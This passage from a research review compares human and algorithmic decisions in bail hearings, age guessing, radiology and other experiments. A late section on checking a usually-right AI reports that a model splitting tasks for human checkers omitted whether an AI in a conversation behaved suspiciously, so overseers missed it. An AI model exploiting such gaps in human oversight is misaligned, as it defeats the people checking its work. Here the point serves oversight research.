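Few judges release everyone in such a group, so the researchers estimate what the misconduct rate would be if one did. Suppose judges who release 80% of a group see a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who release 90% see 13%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% when everyone is released. For the real defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8%.

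Repeating this for other cut-offs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, and the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. A strict judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, but releases fewer of them, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that release rate, however often she overruled it. Judges do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants' risk differently. The comparison does not measure how many people should be in jail.

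### Nine judges in ten did worse

An estimated 90% of judges had more misconduct among the defendants they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate, and 10% had less. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

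| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 90% | 69% |
| Curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |

Most judges do worse than the algorithm in every version, but whether most do worse than chance depends on the method and the outcome. The comparison with chance relies on an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%, which would mean judges tended to jail lower-risk defendants than the ones they released. But the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the gap could easily be noise.

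Angelova and colleagues also conclude that the best 10% of judges are fairer than the algorithm. The researchers measure fairness by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of all judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomized trial in Wisconsin of another points system, the Public Safety Assessment. Judges went against its recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, seeing the recommendations did not significantly change the judges' error rates. The algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judges because it recommended cash bail too readily.

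### What the better judges may know

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into a stronger and a weaker group. Because the estimates for individual judges are noisy, they used a generous cutoff, counting a judge as stronger if the estimated chance that she does worse than the algorithm was below 90%. The stronger group, which handled about a fifth of the cases, therefore probably includes some judges who do worse than the algorithm. Misconduct by defendants was 1.5 points lower under the stronger judges than it would have been under the algorithm, and 3.5 points higher under the weaker judges. Luck probably exaggerates this difference, because the same cases were used to group the judges and to compare them. But luck doesn't explain all of it, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second.

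The stronger and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts that the algorithm uses. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that contextual information, which the judges have and the algorithm lacks, helped the stronger judges and misled the weaker ones.

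Judges get a report on each defendant that contains much of this information, including the address, details of the charges and any warnings from court staff. Weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release defendants with an out-of-state address, and stronger judges were 3 points less likely, although such an address predicts little about misconduct. Weaker judges also gave less weight than stronger ones to violent charges, which do predict misconduct. In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the weaker ones attached more importance to race, and the stronger ones to mental health, drug problems and money.

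It is still unclear what the stronger judges know that gives them their 1.5-point lead over the algorithm. When the researchers added contextual information from the reports to their model, it explained almost none of the lead. Yet judges usually decide from the report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes, so they may be picking up details in the reports that the researchers' coding missed.

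The stronger judges may also have prevented misconduct rather than predicted it better. They ordered supervision 13 percentage points more often than the weaker judges and drug or alcohol treatment 9 points more often, and they used cash bail less. If supervision or treatment reduces misconduct, their defendants would commit less of it even if these judges were no better at telling who was risky.

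The weaker judges also seem to react more to striking events. In the four shifts after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges released unrelated defendants at a rate 5.6 percentage points lower, while stronger judges hardly changed. The difference between the groups is only suggestive (p = 0.064). Angelova and colleagues see this as an overreaction to a vivid case. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests another possibility, that such cases draw public attention to lenient judges and make further mistakes riskier for them.

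### What a proxy for the judge would need

In the age-guessing task, the experimenters chose photographs so that the AI would beat the average participant but not the best. Nobody arranged this in the bail court, but 10% of judges still beat the algorithm. Those judges had seen the algorithm's recommendation, so they are more comparable to participants who saw the AI's estimates than to the 6% of participants who matched or beat the AI when working alone. About a third of the participants who saw the estimates did at least as well as the AI, though luck accounts for part of that figure.

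The best participants and the best judges also succeed for different reasons. Participants have only the information given to the AI and have to read the face better, whereas a judge can beat the algorithm by knowing more, as a radiologist might by knowing a patient's clinical history. A better age model could therefore remove the participants' advantage entirely, but a judge who knew about a threatened witness would still have information missing from a better bail model with the same inputs. When Angelova and colleagues tried a more sophisticated algorithm on the same facts, it lowered misconduct by only 0.4 points, and an estimated 5% of judges still beat it.

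A proxy task for the judge's decision would therefore have to give participants facts that the algorithm lacks, some useful and some not, without saying which are which. In the age task, an experimenter could add the year each person left school and their favourite colour. Replacing faces with crimes would not be enough. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe experiments in which members of the public predict reoffending from short descriptions containing the same facts that the algorithm uses, so they have neither a real judge's extra knowledge nor the irrelevant details that might distract one.

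*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* comes closer to the judges' situation, because its participants knew things the algorithm did not. They predicted demand for 20 products and tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm much the same weight whether or not they knew something useful. This raised their errors by 20% to 61%. Telling them which facts the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) points out that people in real settings often lack this information.

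The feedback would also have to change, because judges can learn that they were wrong to release someone but never that they were wrong to jail someone. An experimenter could imitate this by revealing a person's age only when the participant answers "over 21".

### Recommendations that share the blame

A judge may face public criticism or lose an election if someone they release commits a crime, but nobody finds out when they jail someone who would have been harmless. Albright argues that an algorithm's recommendation changes these incentives because the judge can share the blame with the algorithm's designers.

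Suppose that requiring money for release keeps half of defendants in jail, and that a judge minds being blamed for a released defendant's misconduct five times as much as she minds jailing someone. She requires money if

0.5 × 1 < (chance of misconduct) × 5

which means whenever the chance is above 10%. If a recommendation to be lenient halves the blame, the 5 becomes 2.5 and her threshold rises to 20%. She now releases a defendant with a 15% risk without asking for money, although her estimate of the risk has not changed.

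Albright tested this using a change in Kentucky's law. Judges could already hear whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011, the law also recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient decisions, initially 31%, rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

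Some of that increase may have come from the ratings themselves, since the law also made judges consider them. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail before the law, and 12.7 points more likely afterwards. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the ratings, Albright attributes 4.6 to 6.2 points of the change to the recommendation. That is an increase of 30–40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the line who got lenient bail.

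The increase fits the idea that recommendations protect judges from blame, but Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may have become more lenient because the legislature had asked them to, or because they had to give a reason, however brief, if they disagreed with the recommendation.

Judges' behaviour around elections is further evidence that they think about criticism. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

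An anonymous participant guessing ages online doesn't answer to voters, and she loses the same amount whether she wrongly answers "over 21" or "under 21". She may follow the AI because she thinks it is right, but she has no reason to follow it to avoid blame. An experimenter could fine participants more for mistakes made against the AI's advice, but would have to choose how large to make the fine, and therefore how strongly to push them to follow the advice.

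## What the laboratory changes: stakes and rare cases

A wrong answer in the age-guessing experiment costs a participant almost nothing, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumour may shorten a patient's life by years. The computer scores just one of the participant's 160 answers to set her chance of a $5 bonus. If she gives a 70% chance that someone is over 21 and the person is younger, her chance of the bonus is only a quarter of a percentage point lower than if the person had been over 21, a difference worth about one cent.

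Half of the people in the age task were over 21, and the experiments with dots, squares and mammograms were split just as evenly. But breast screening in North America finds cancer in only three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Researchers have varied both the stakes of a decision and how often the thing people are looking for appears.

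### Describing a decision as important

Experimenters can raise the stakes by telling participants that a decision matters, by paying them more for right answers, or by making someone else bear the consequences of their mistakes. Telling them is the cheapest method. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, recruited 905 people online and kept the answers of 600. Most of the others failed strict checks for bots and inattention.

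Participants played a manager who assigns projects to either an employee or an AI system. For each of 63 projects, they saw how much more or less accurate the employee would be than the AI, and how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 to 100. A label gave the project's importance to the organisation as low, medium or high. Collins and colleagues fitted this model to the choices at each level:

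log-odds of choosing the employee = a + b × (employee's accuracy − AI's accuracy) + c × enjoyment

The ratio b/c is an exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy.

| Stated stakes | Weight on enjoyment (c) | Exchange rate (b/c) | Enjoyment that offsets a 10-point accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.027 | 2.96 | 30 points |
| Medium | 0.026 | 4.03 | 40 points |
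| High | 0.018 | 6.11 | 61 points |

Participants gave accuracy more weight relative to enjoyment as the stated stakes rose. In a separate experiment, 200 people made the same choices without being told the stakes. Their exchange rate was 3.46, which falls between the rates for low and medium stakes. People who hear nothing about the stakes may therefore treat a decision as fairly unimportant.

However, the participants' choices had no real consequences and did not affect their pay. Collins and colleagues also gave nearly the same instructions to 21 language models, and 20 of them changed their choices more between low and high stakes than people did. A language model has nothing to lose, so changing choices in response to a stakes label is weak evidence of feeling the stakes. Participants may have answered as they thought a sensible manager would. The projects had no correct assignment,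 so the experiment cannot show whether people judge more accurately when they believe a decision is important.

### Paying more for right answers

Bonuses are the usual way to give a laboratory decision real consequences. Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers published up to November 2023, and 52 of them mention a bonus. Some researchers wrote that the bonus was meant to simulate stakes or make participants pay attention, but they rarely explained how they chose the amount. One scheme paid five cents for a correct prediction and deducted two cents for a wrong one.

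Only 12 of the papers discuss the effects of their incentives, and the few direct tests had conflicting results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance on the AI. Another found that the amount at stake did not change lay people's trust in a model, at least over the small range it tested. Both results may be right, because the tests used different tasks and measured different outcomes.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested much larger payments, though without an algorithm. They ran the experiment with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer large bonuses relative to local incomes. Students first answered two questions for no bonus, then two questions of another kind for a bonus. About half were offered 13,000 shillings (about $130), more than the typical student's monthly income, and the rest were offered 130 shillings (about $1.30).

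The questions are well known for leading people to wrong answers. One set contains short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10. In another question, people estimate the chance that a woman with a positive breast screening result has cancer. They are told that one in a hundred women has cancer, and that the test detects 80% of cancers but also flags 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, about eight with cancer and 95 without it test positive, so the answer is about 8%, but most people's answers are far too high. In a third set, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds.

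| Task | Right with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus | Extra time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting answer | 38% | +10 points | 35% |
| Screening and similar problems, as percentages | 11% | −3 points | 47% |
| The same problems, as counts with a diagram | 25% | +8 points | 52% |
| Card problem, abstract | 19% | −5 points | 30% |
| Card problem, about drinking age | 59% | +3 points | 28% |

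Students worked longer for the large bonus, but only their improvement on the puzzles was larger than chance would easily explain. In another task, a random number pulled students' estimates towards it just as strongly when more money was at stake. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 economists and students to predict the results, and the average prediction was that the large bonus would improve performance by about 25%.

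The students seem to have tried harder without knowing what to do differently. A second look at the puzzles often shows that the tempting answer is wrong, but a person who does not know how to combine the numbers in the screening problem can spend ten minutes on it and still get it wrong. For some of the less precise estimates, such as the eight-point gain on the problems with a diagram, the real improvement could be as large as 18 points.

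Some errors in the experiments with algorithms probably also come from not knowing what to do. The radiologists seem to have counted the AI's evidence twice, which is a mistake in combining probabilities, and the chance of a $120 bonus made no significant difference to their readings. Other errors look more like a lack of effort. The students judging moving dots had to wait a second for each recommendation and often did not ask for one, and more money might well have changed that. Low stakes are therefore a stronger objection to experiments where people can save time or effort by ignoring the algorithm.

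### Mistakes that someone else pays for

In all these payment schemes, participants gain or lose only their own money. A radiologist's mistake harms the patient, and a judge who releases the wrong person may also face public blame. People may take more care when their mistakes hurt someone else, or they may try harder to avoid only one kind of mistake, for example by calling more patients back for tests. A larger bonus for accuracy would reproduce the extra care but not the one-sided caution.

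The managers in Collins and colleagues' experiment took account of someone else, an imaginary employee. Without a stakes label, they gave enjoyment more weight when the employee would dislike a project than when the employee would like it. An experimenter could make the harm real by letting participants' wrong answers reduce a payment to another person, though this harm would still be much less serious than a missed cancer.

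Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms when a patient seemed to be at stake and when none did. The radiologists missed more cancers when they thought the patients were real, probably because cancers are also much rarer in real screening.

### Searching for something that is almost never there

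Wolfe and colleagues were the first to measure this effect in ordinary visual search. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Participants could look at each image for as long as they liked, so the misses were not due to targets disappearing too soon.

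People change how they search when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each trial, answered "absent" sooner, and raised their threshold for answering "present". As a result, they missed more targets but gave fewer false alarms.

A higher threshold is not necessarily a mistake. In signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how rare the target is and how bad each error is. Compared with the best threshold when half of the cases are positive and both errors are equally bad, it should rise by

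shift = ln(odds against a target × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) ÷ d′

The table applies this to a reader with a d′ of 2.

| Cases with a target | Cost of a miss | Best shift | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 0 | 16% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 2.3 | 90% |
| 1% | 20 times a false alarm | 0.8 | 42% |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 0 | 16% |

Someone searching for rare targets who only wanted to be right as often as possible should miss nine in ten of them. Missing 30% is a problem only because a missed cancer or bomb is so much worse than a false alarm. An experimenter who makes targets rare but pays the same for every correct answer therefore rewards people for missing them.

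*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved people's ability to find rare targets, compared with equal rewards. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

### Fifty cancers hidden in the daily work

To test the effect in a clinic, Evans and colleagues gave invented names and records to 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, then mixed them into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. They added the cases slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each inserted case was read by one of fourteen radiologists. None reported noticing that a case did not belong, and they learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

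Nine months after this part ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and half of the cases now showed cancer.

| | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases called abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clinical work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers is too large to be chance, but the difference in false alarms could be. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. The cancers in the study were also harder to find than usual, because some came from mammograms that radiologists had originally called normal. The 30% miss rate is therefore not an estimate of how many cancers screening misses in general.

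Besides making cancers more common, the laboratory session removed the interruptions of a working day, and readers knew that someone would score them. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses there. They could not separate the other differences from the effect of rarity, because raising the share of cancers to 50% in the clinic would have alerted the radiologists at once, and a laboratory session with 1% cancers would have required thousands of normal mammograms.

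The published rates suggest that a higher threshold explains only part of the result. Readers in the laboratory had a d′ of about 1.8. At the clinic's false alarm rate of 20%, that d′ would mean missing about 17% of the cancers, compared with the 30% missed in the clinic. The remaining difference could be chance, since the clinical figure is based on only 50 cancers, or it could come from shorter searches or distractions. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that rarity did not change how well radiologists ranked cases, which fits a change in threshold but not a loss of sensitivity.

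The evidence from airports is less direct. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which US airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare, and experiments in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. But without their miss rate for frequent targets, we can't tell how many of those misses were due to rarity.

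### Why the effect carried over to professionals

It probably helped that researchers knew exactly which feature of the job to copy, the frequency of targets. An experimenter can set it to 1% for letters on a screen as well as for weapons in bags. The effect also depends little on what people are looking for. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it appears when people search for a letter T among Ls, and among trained radiologists and security officers. Experience may not protect professionals, because years of screening teach them that almost every case is normal.

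The effect is also hard to remove, so it is more likely to persist in other settings. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce it, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. People found more of the rare targets only when they were given short periods of frequent targets with feedback, and they also gave more false alarms.

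By contrast, experimenters can measure people's calibration but can't easily set it, and its link to the gain from an algorithm was weaker among radiologists than among people judging faces. Even for rare targets, the direction of the effect carried over to the clinic more clearly than its size. When targets had a frequency of 1%, people missed 30% of them both in Wolfe and colleagues' first experiment and in the clinic, but the match is a coincidence because the images were not equally hard.

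### Rare cases and an algorithm's warnings

Rarity also changes how often an algorithm is right when it flags a case. Suppose an algorithm detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women, as in the screening problem. If half of the women in an experiment have cancer, 89% of its flags are correct. The same algorithm is correct in only 8% of its flags if one woman in a hundred has cancer. A reader who follows nearly every flag does well in the experiment, but in a screening clinic she would call back hundreds of healthy women.

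An experiment with many positive cases can therefore make good judgment look like under-reliance. Someone who rejects nine flags in ten is ignoring useful advice if half of the cases are positive, but may be right to reject them if hardly any are. In the radiology experiment, about 15% of the chest X-ray cases needed follow-up, which is a smaller share than in most laboratory image sets but still far larger than in breast screening.

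Kunar and colleagues have studied how computer prompts, which mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, affect the search for rare cancers. Correct prompts helped people find cancers, but people were more likely to miss a cancer when the computer failed to mark it. Prompts can thus make up for the effect of rarity on the cancers they mark and worsen it on the rest. How well the reader and the computer do together depends on how many cancers the computer misses, which an experimenter can set by using a simulated aid.

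### The same plates of food with a different question

Buçinca and colleagues tested directly whether results on a proxy task predict results on the "actual" task, in which people make the decision themselves with an AI's help. They use "proxy task" more narrowly than this report does, to mean an experiment in which people predict what an AI will answer. Researchers often use such experiments to find out whether an AI's explanations are easy to understand.

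Both tasks used the same 24 pictures of plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers by showing either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, 102 people gave their own answers, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with a different kind of explanation in each half of the session.

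| | Proxy task | Actual task |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A designer who ran only the proxy task would have found no difference in performance between the two explanations and would have expected users to prefer the similar plates. In the actual task, people preferred the list of ingredients, but they were better at rejecting the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates. Asking them which explanation they liked would have led to the worse choice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

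Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can make their own decision while hardly looking at the explanation. When they asked 11 other people to think aloud while doing the actual task, eight preferred the similar plates, matching the preference in the proxy task. Talking may have made them study the explanations, though 11 people are too few to be sure.

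The experiment is a limited test of proxy tasks in general. The "actual" task was a ten-minute online task about photographs, and nobody's diet depended on the answers. Different people did the two tasks, for different pay. The actual task was also so hard that people without the AI were right only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. With the AI's recommendations and explanations they were right 74% of the time, about the same as the AI alone.

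Participants guessing ages or judging dots make their own decisions, so they avoid the problem that Buçinca and colleagues found. But some designs make people attend to the advice more than they would at work, for example by asking them to reconsider every answer after seeing the advice. In Tejeda and colleagues' experiments with noisy photographs, answering before seeing the advice made no clear difference, which suggests that this extra attention is not always a serious problem.

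### From moving dots to an image generator

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people who work with a biased algorithm become more biased themselves. They began with an artificial task, then moved to a widely used AI system.

In the dot experiment, 120 people saw 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They did this for 30 displays alone, then for 30 displays with each of three simulated algorithms. One algorithm was always correct. Another gave estimates about 25 percentage points too high on average. The third was randomly too high or too low, and its average error was the same size as the biased one's. Participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's answer for that display, so they could not copy it.

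With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 points when they worked alone. In a follow-up with 50 people who saw only the biased algorithm, estimates rose by about five points, and the bias grew during the session. The correct algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. This supports the suspicion that some participants in the age-guessing experiment learned about faces from the AI, although that AI was often wrong and nobody told them when.

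For the second test, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers. White men appeared in 85% of the images, well above their share of the profession. In an experiment, 100 people saw sets of six faces, with one man and one woman from each of three groups: White, Asian and Black. They chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Some then looked at the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group looked at fractal patterns. Afterward, everyone chose again.

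| | White man chosen before | White man chosen after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the generated images | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The difference in change between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), and a follow-up with a slightly different task gave similar results. The dot experiment therefore predicted the direction of the effect for a real AI system and a social judgment. It could not have predicted the size, because choosing a financial manager from six strangers has no correct answer against which to measure bias.

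The two experiments also differ in what people saw. The dot algorithm answered the same question as the participants, whereas the generated images were examples that people looked at without making a decision. Participants may have taken the images as information about who financial managers are, or guessed what the experimenters expected. Glickman and Sharot did not measure how long the effect lasted. The second experiment used a more realistic algorithm, but the stakes were still low. The dot task paid a performance bonus of £0.50 to £2, while the image task paid only by the hour, and nobody got or lost a job because of the answers.

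## What happens when the algorithm is better than nearly everyone

In the age-guessing experiment, an age-estimation model from 2015 was more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than a few of them. Caplin and colleagues' 2024 working paper treated this pattern as generally true of AI. The experiment's design depends on this pattern, because a participant who may be better than the algorithm has to decide when to follow it. If the algorithm were better than everyone and saw everything they saw, most people would do best to copy it.

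### Age estimation and X-rays now

In 2014, the best age-estimation program tested by NIST, the US standards agency, was off by an average of 4.3 years on visa photographs. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, report that the lowest error on the same collection had fallen to 3.1 years. Their August 2025 update covers 33 programs, whose accuracy varies widely. For people aged 18 to 24, the range closest to the age task, the best programs were off by 1.9 years on police photographs and 2.6 years on visa photographs, while the worst were off by 7.5 and 10.5 years. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes new entries from four companies in May 2026.

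In *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, ten freely available models and 30 students estimated the ages of the same 240 faces. The models had smaller errors on average in most age groups, and the students did better only on faces of people in their seventies. Even there, the students beat only the average of the ten models. MiVOLO v2, a model from 2024, was off by 3.3 years on average for faces aged 60 to 79, while the line fitted to the students' errors gives about seven years at age 70. The software is also improving. In *Facial age estimation in AIs*, Aizic, Yam and Ganel tested 12 systems in 2022 and again in 2025, and nine had become more accurate.

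One of the ten models was a version of the 2015 network that Caplin and colleagues used. Its average error on faces aged 20 to 39 was 2.7 years, the smallest of the ten, so a newer model is not necessarily more accurate on the faces in the age task.

These comparisons use people's average error, but the intended ordering concerns the best people. The published errors allow a rough estimate for them. Suppose a program's errors follow a normal distribution and average 2.2 years, the best result for young adults in photographs from immigration offices. The standard deviation is then

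2.2 × √(π/2) ≈ 2.8 years

Such a program would be right about 88% of the time on faces two to five years from the cut-off of 21, as in the experiment. This figure is probably too high, because the same calculation gives 83% for the 2015 model, which was right on only 76% of the experiment's photographs. If the newer program also lost seven points, it would be right 81% of the time, and perhaps one person in 400 would truly be better, compared with about one in 50 for the 2015 model. A group of 239 participants might well contain nobody who could beat the newer program, though the errors in this estimate come from different sets of photographs.

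AI's standing on chest X-rays is less clear. The model in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment dates from 2019, so its rank is a poor guide to what radiologists would face today. That rank also depended on whose readings set the correct answer, which is a bigger problem for stronger models. An algorithm that read X-rays better than the five specialists would still be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them, so the experiment could not show that it was better.

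### Gains and losses in 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments gave 370 results. To compare results across different tasks, they expressed the differences between scores in units of standard deviation, using Hedges' g.

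On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

The age-guessing experiment fits this pattern. Participants who had the AI's help did worse than the AI alone by about half a standard deviation of the unaided scores.

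Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which only the task changed, while the design, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy stayed the same. In one version, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and in another they classified photographs of birds. The last two rows of the table are calculated on the assumption that people's errors were unrelated to the AI's and that the two together were never right when both were wrong alone.

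| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 90% |
| Disagreements they had to settle correctly to match the better one | 69% | 61% |
| Disagreements they did settle correctly | 60% | 86% |

The combination scored four points lower than the AI alone on hotel reviews and nine points higher than people alone on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves, and the last row is consistent with that.

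However, the result could change from a loss to a gain even if people settled disagreements equally well in both tasks. If they settled 65% correctly in each, they would score about two points below the AI on hotel reviews and one point above people alone on birds. An experimenter can therefore turn a loss into a gain by making a task easier for people while the AI's accuracy stays the same, without changing how people use advice. Readers need to know how accurate people and the AI were alone to interpret a finding that they "do worse together".

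*A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems* lists 79 results from studies published in 2021. In 38% of them, people and computers together did better than either did alone. When 49 researchers in the field guessed this figure, their median answer was 50%. In one study, people answered questions correctly 57% of the time and the computer 50%, but together they reached as much as 78%. In another, people chose the right drug 36% of the time and the computer 67%, but people with the computer's help were still right only 34% to 37% of the time.

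Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign difficulty at random, so experiments with stronger people may also have differed in other ways. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the moderators they tested explain only part of that variation. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, so the analysis provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Neither explaining the AI's answer nor showing its confidence made a significant difference on average, which casts doubt on these two popular remedies.

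### Checking a system that is usually right

If people can't improve on the algorithm, it may not matter much in an experiment about guessing ages, but it matters more when their job is to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Xu and colleagues studied this problem to find out whether people could help oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

The study used the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, where human help seemed most likely to be useful. On the 122 questions used for scoring, the model was right 37.7% of the time and people working alone 28.4%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they were right 38.3% of the time, ahead of the model by less than one question.

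Most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The questions the model got right made up 38% of the set but accounted for about two thirds of the gain. People also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

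Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into parts and pass the doubtful parts to people. This helped with questions about long texts but failed on all three sets of questions about deception. The model divided up the content of a conversation, such as advice about gardening, and left out whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People who see only the parts a system passes to them may have no chance to notice what it left out.

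A checker who only accepts correct suggestions adds nothing to a system that could have given those answers itself. She adds accuracy only if she corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones, which gets harder as the system improves. Suppose she reviews 1,000 yes-or-no answers, overturns 30% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overturns 2% of the right ones. If the system is right 76% of the time, she corrects 72 answers and spoils 15. If it is right 95% of the time, she corrects 15 and spoils 19, so the final answers are slightly worse than the system's own. In general, for a system with accuracy a, she improves on it only if

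share of errors overturned ÷ share of right answers overturned > a ÷ (1 − a)

The ratio has to exceed about 3 for the first system and 19 for the second.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail, people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. A checker who spoils four extra answers but prevents one death has still been useful. Average accuracy alone would not show that benefit.

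Xu and colleagues' participants were members of the public, and specialists might catch many more errors on technical questions. People's mistakes also differed from the model's in some areas. On one set of deception questions, the majority answer of several people was right 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the model, a lead of only one question out of 60. But people detected manipulation while the model detected technical threats, which suggests that people could contribute something on such questions. It was hard to know which ones to give them, because the model's confidence on the deception questions didn't predict whether it was right.

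### What an experimenter can still study

The simplest way to keep the best participants ahead of the algorithm is to use an older algorithm or weaken a new one, as Tejeda and colleagues did when they trained classifiers to several levels of performance. This models workplaces that still use software they bought years ago, or a simple tool like the points system in the bail study, which are common enough to be worth studying. But the results may not hold after a workplace upgrades, because how much the advice helps and how best to use it depend on how much better the algorithm is than the people it advises.

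Experimenters can also choose cases that are hard for the algorithm. This models triage, in which software handles the clear cases and leaves the rest to people. Age checks already work this way. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, a service that must exclude under-18s commonly sets a "challenge age" of 25. Anyone the software estimates to be younger than 25 then has to pass another check. An experimenter could likewise show participants only faces whose estimated age is near the cut-off.

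Selecting cases that are hard for the algorithm will not necessarily put people ahead, because they may find the same cases hard. People working alone were still nine points behind GPT-5-mini on the questions where it was least confident. The experimenter should select cases by the algorithm's confidence, not by its known mistakes. People who use an algorithm at work don't know in advance which cases it will get wrong, and participants who saw mainly wrong advice would learn to distrust an algorithm that is usually right.

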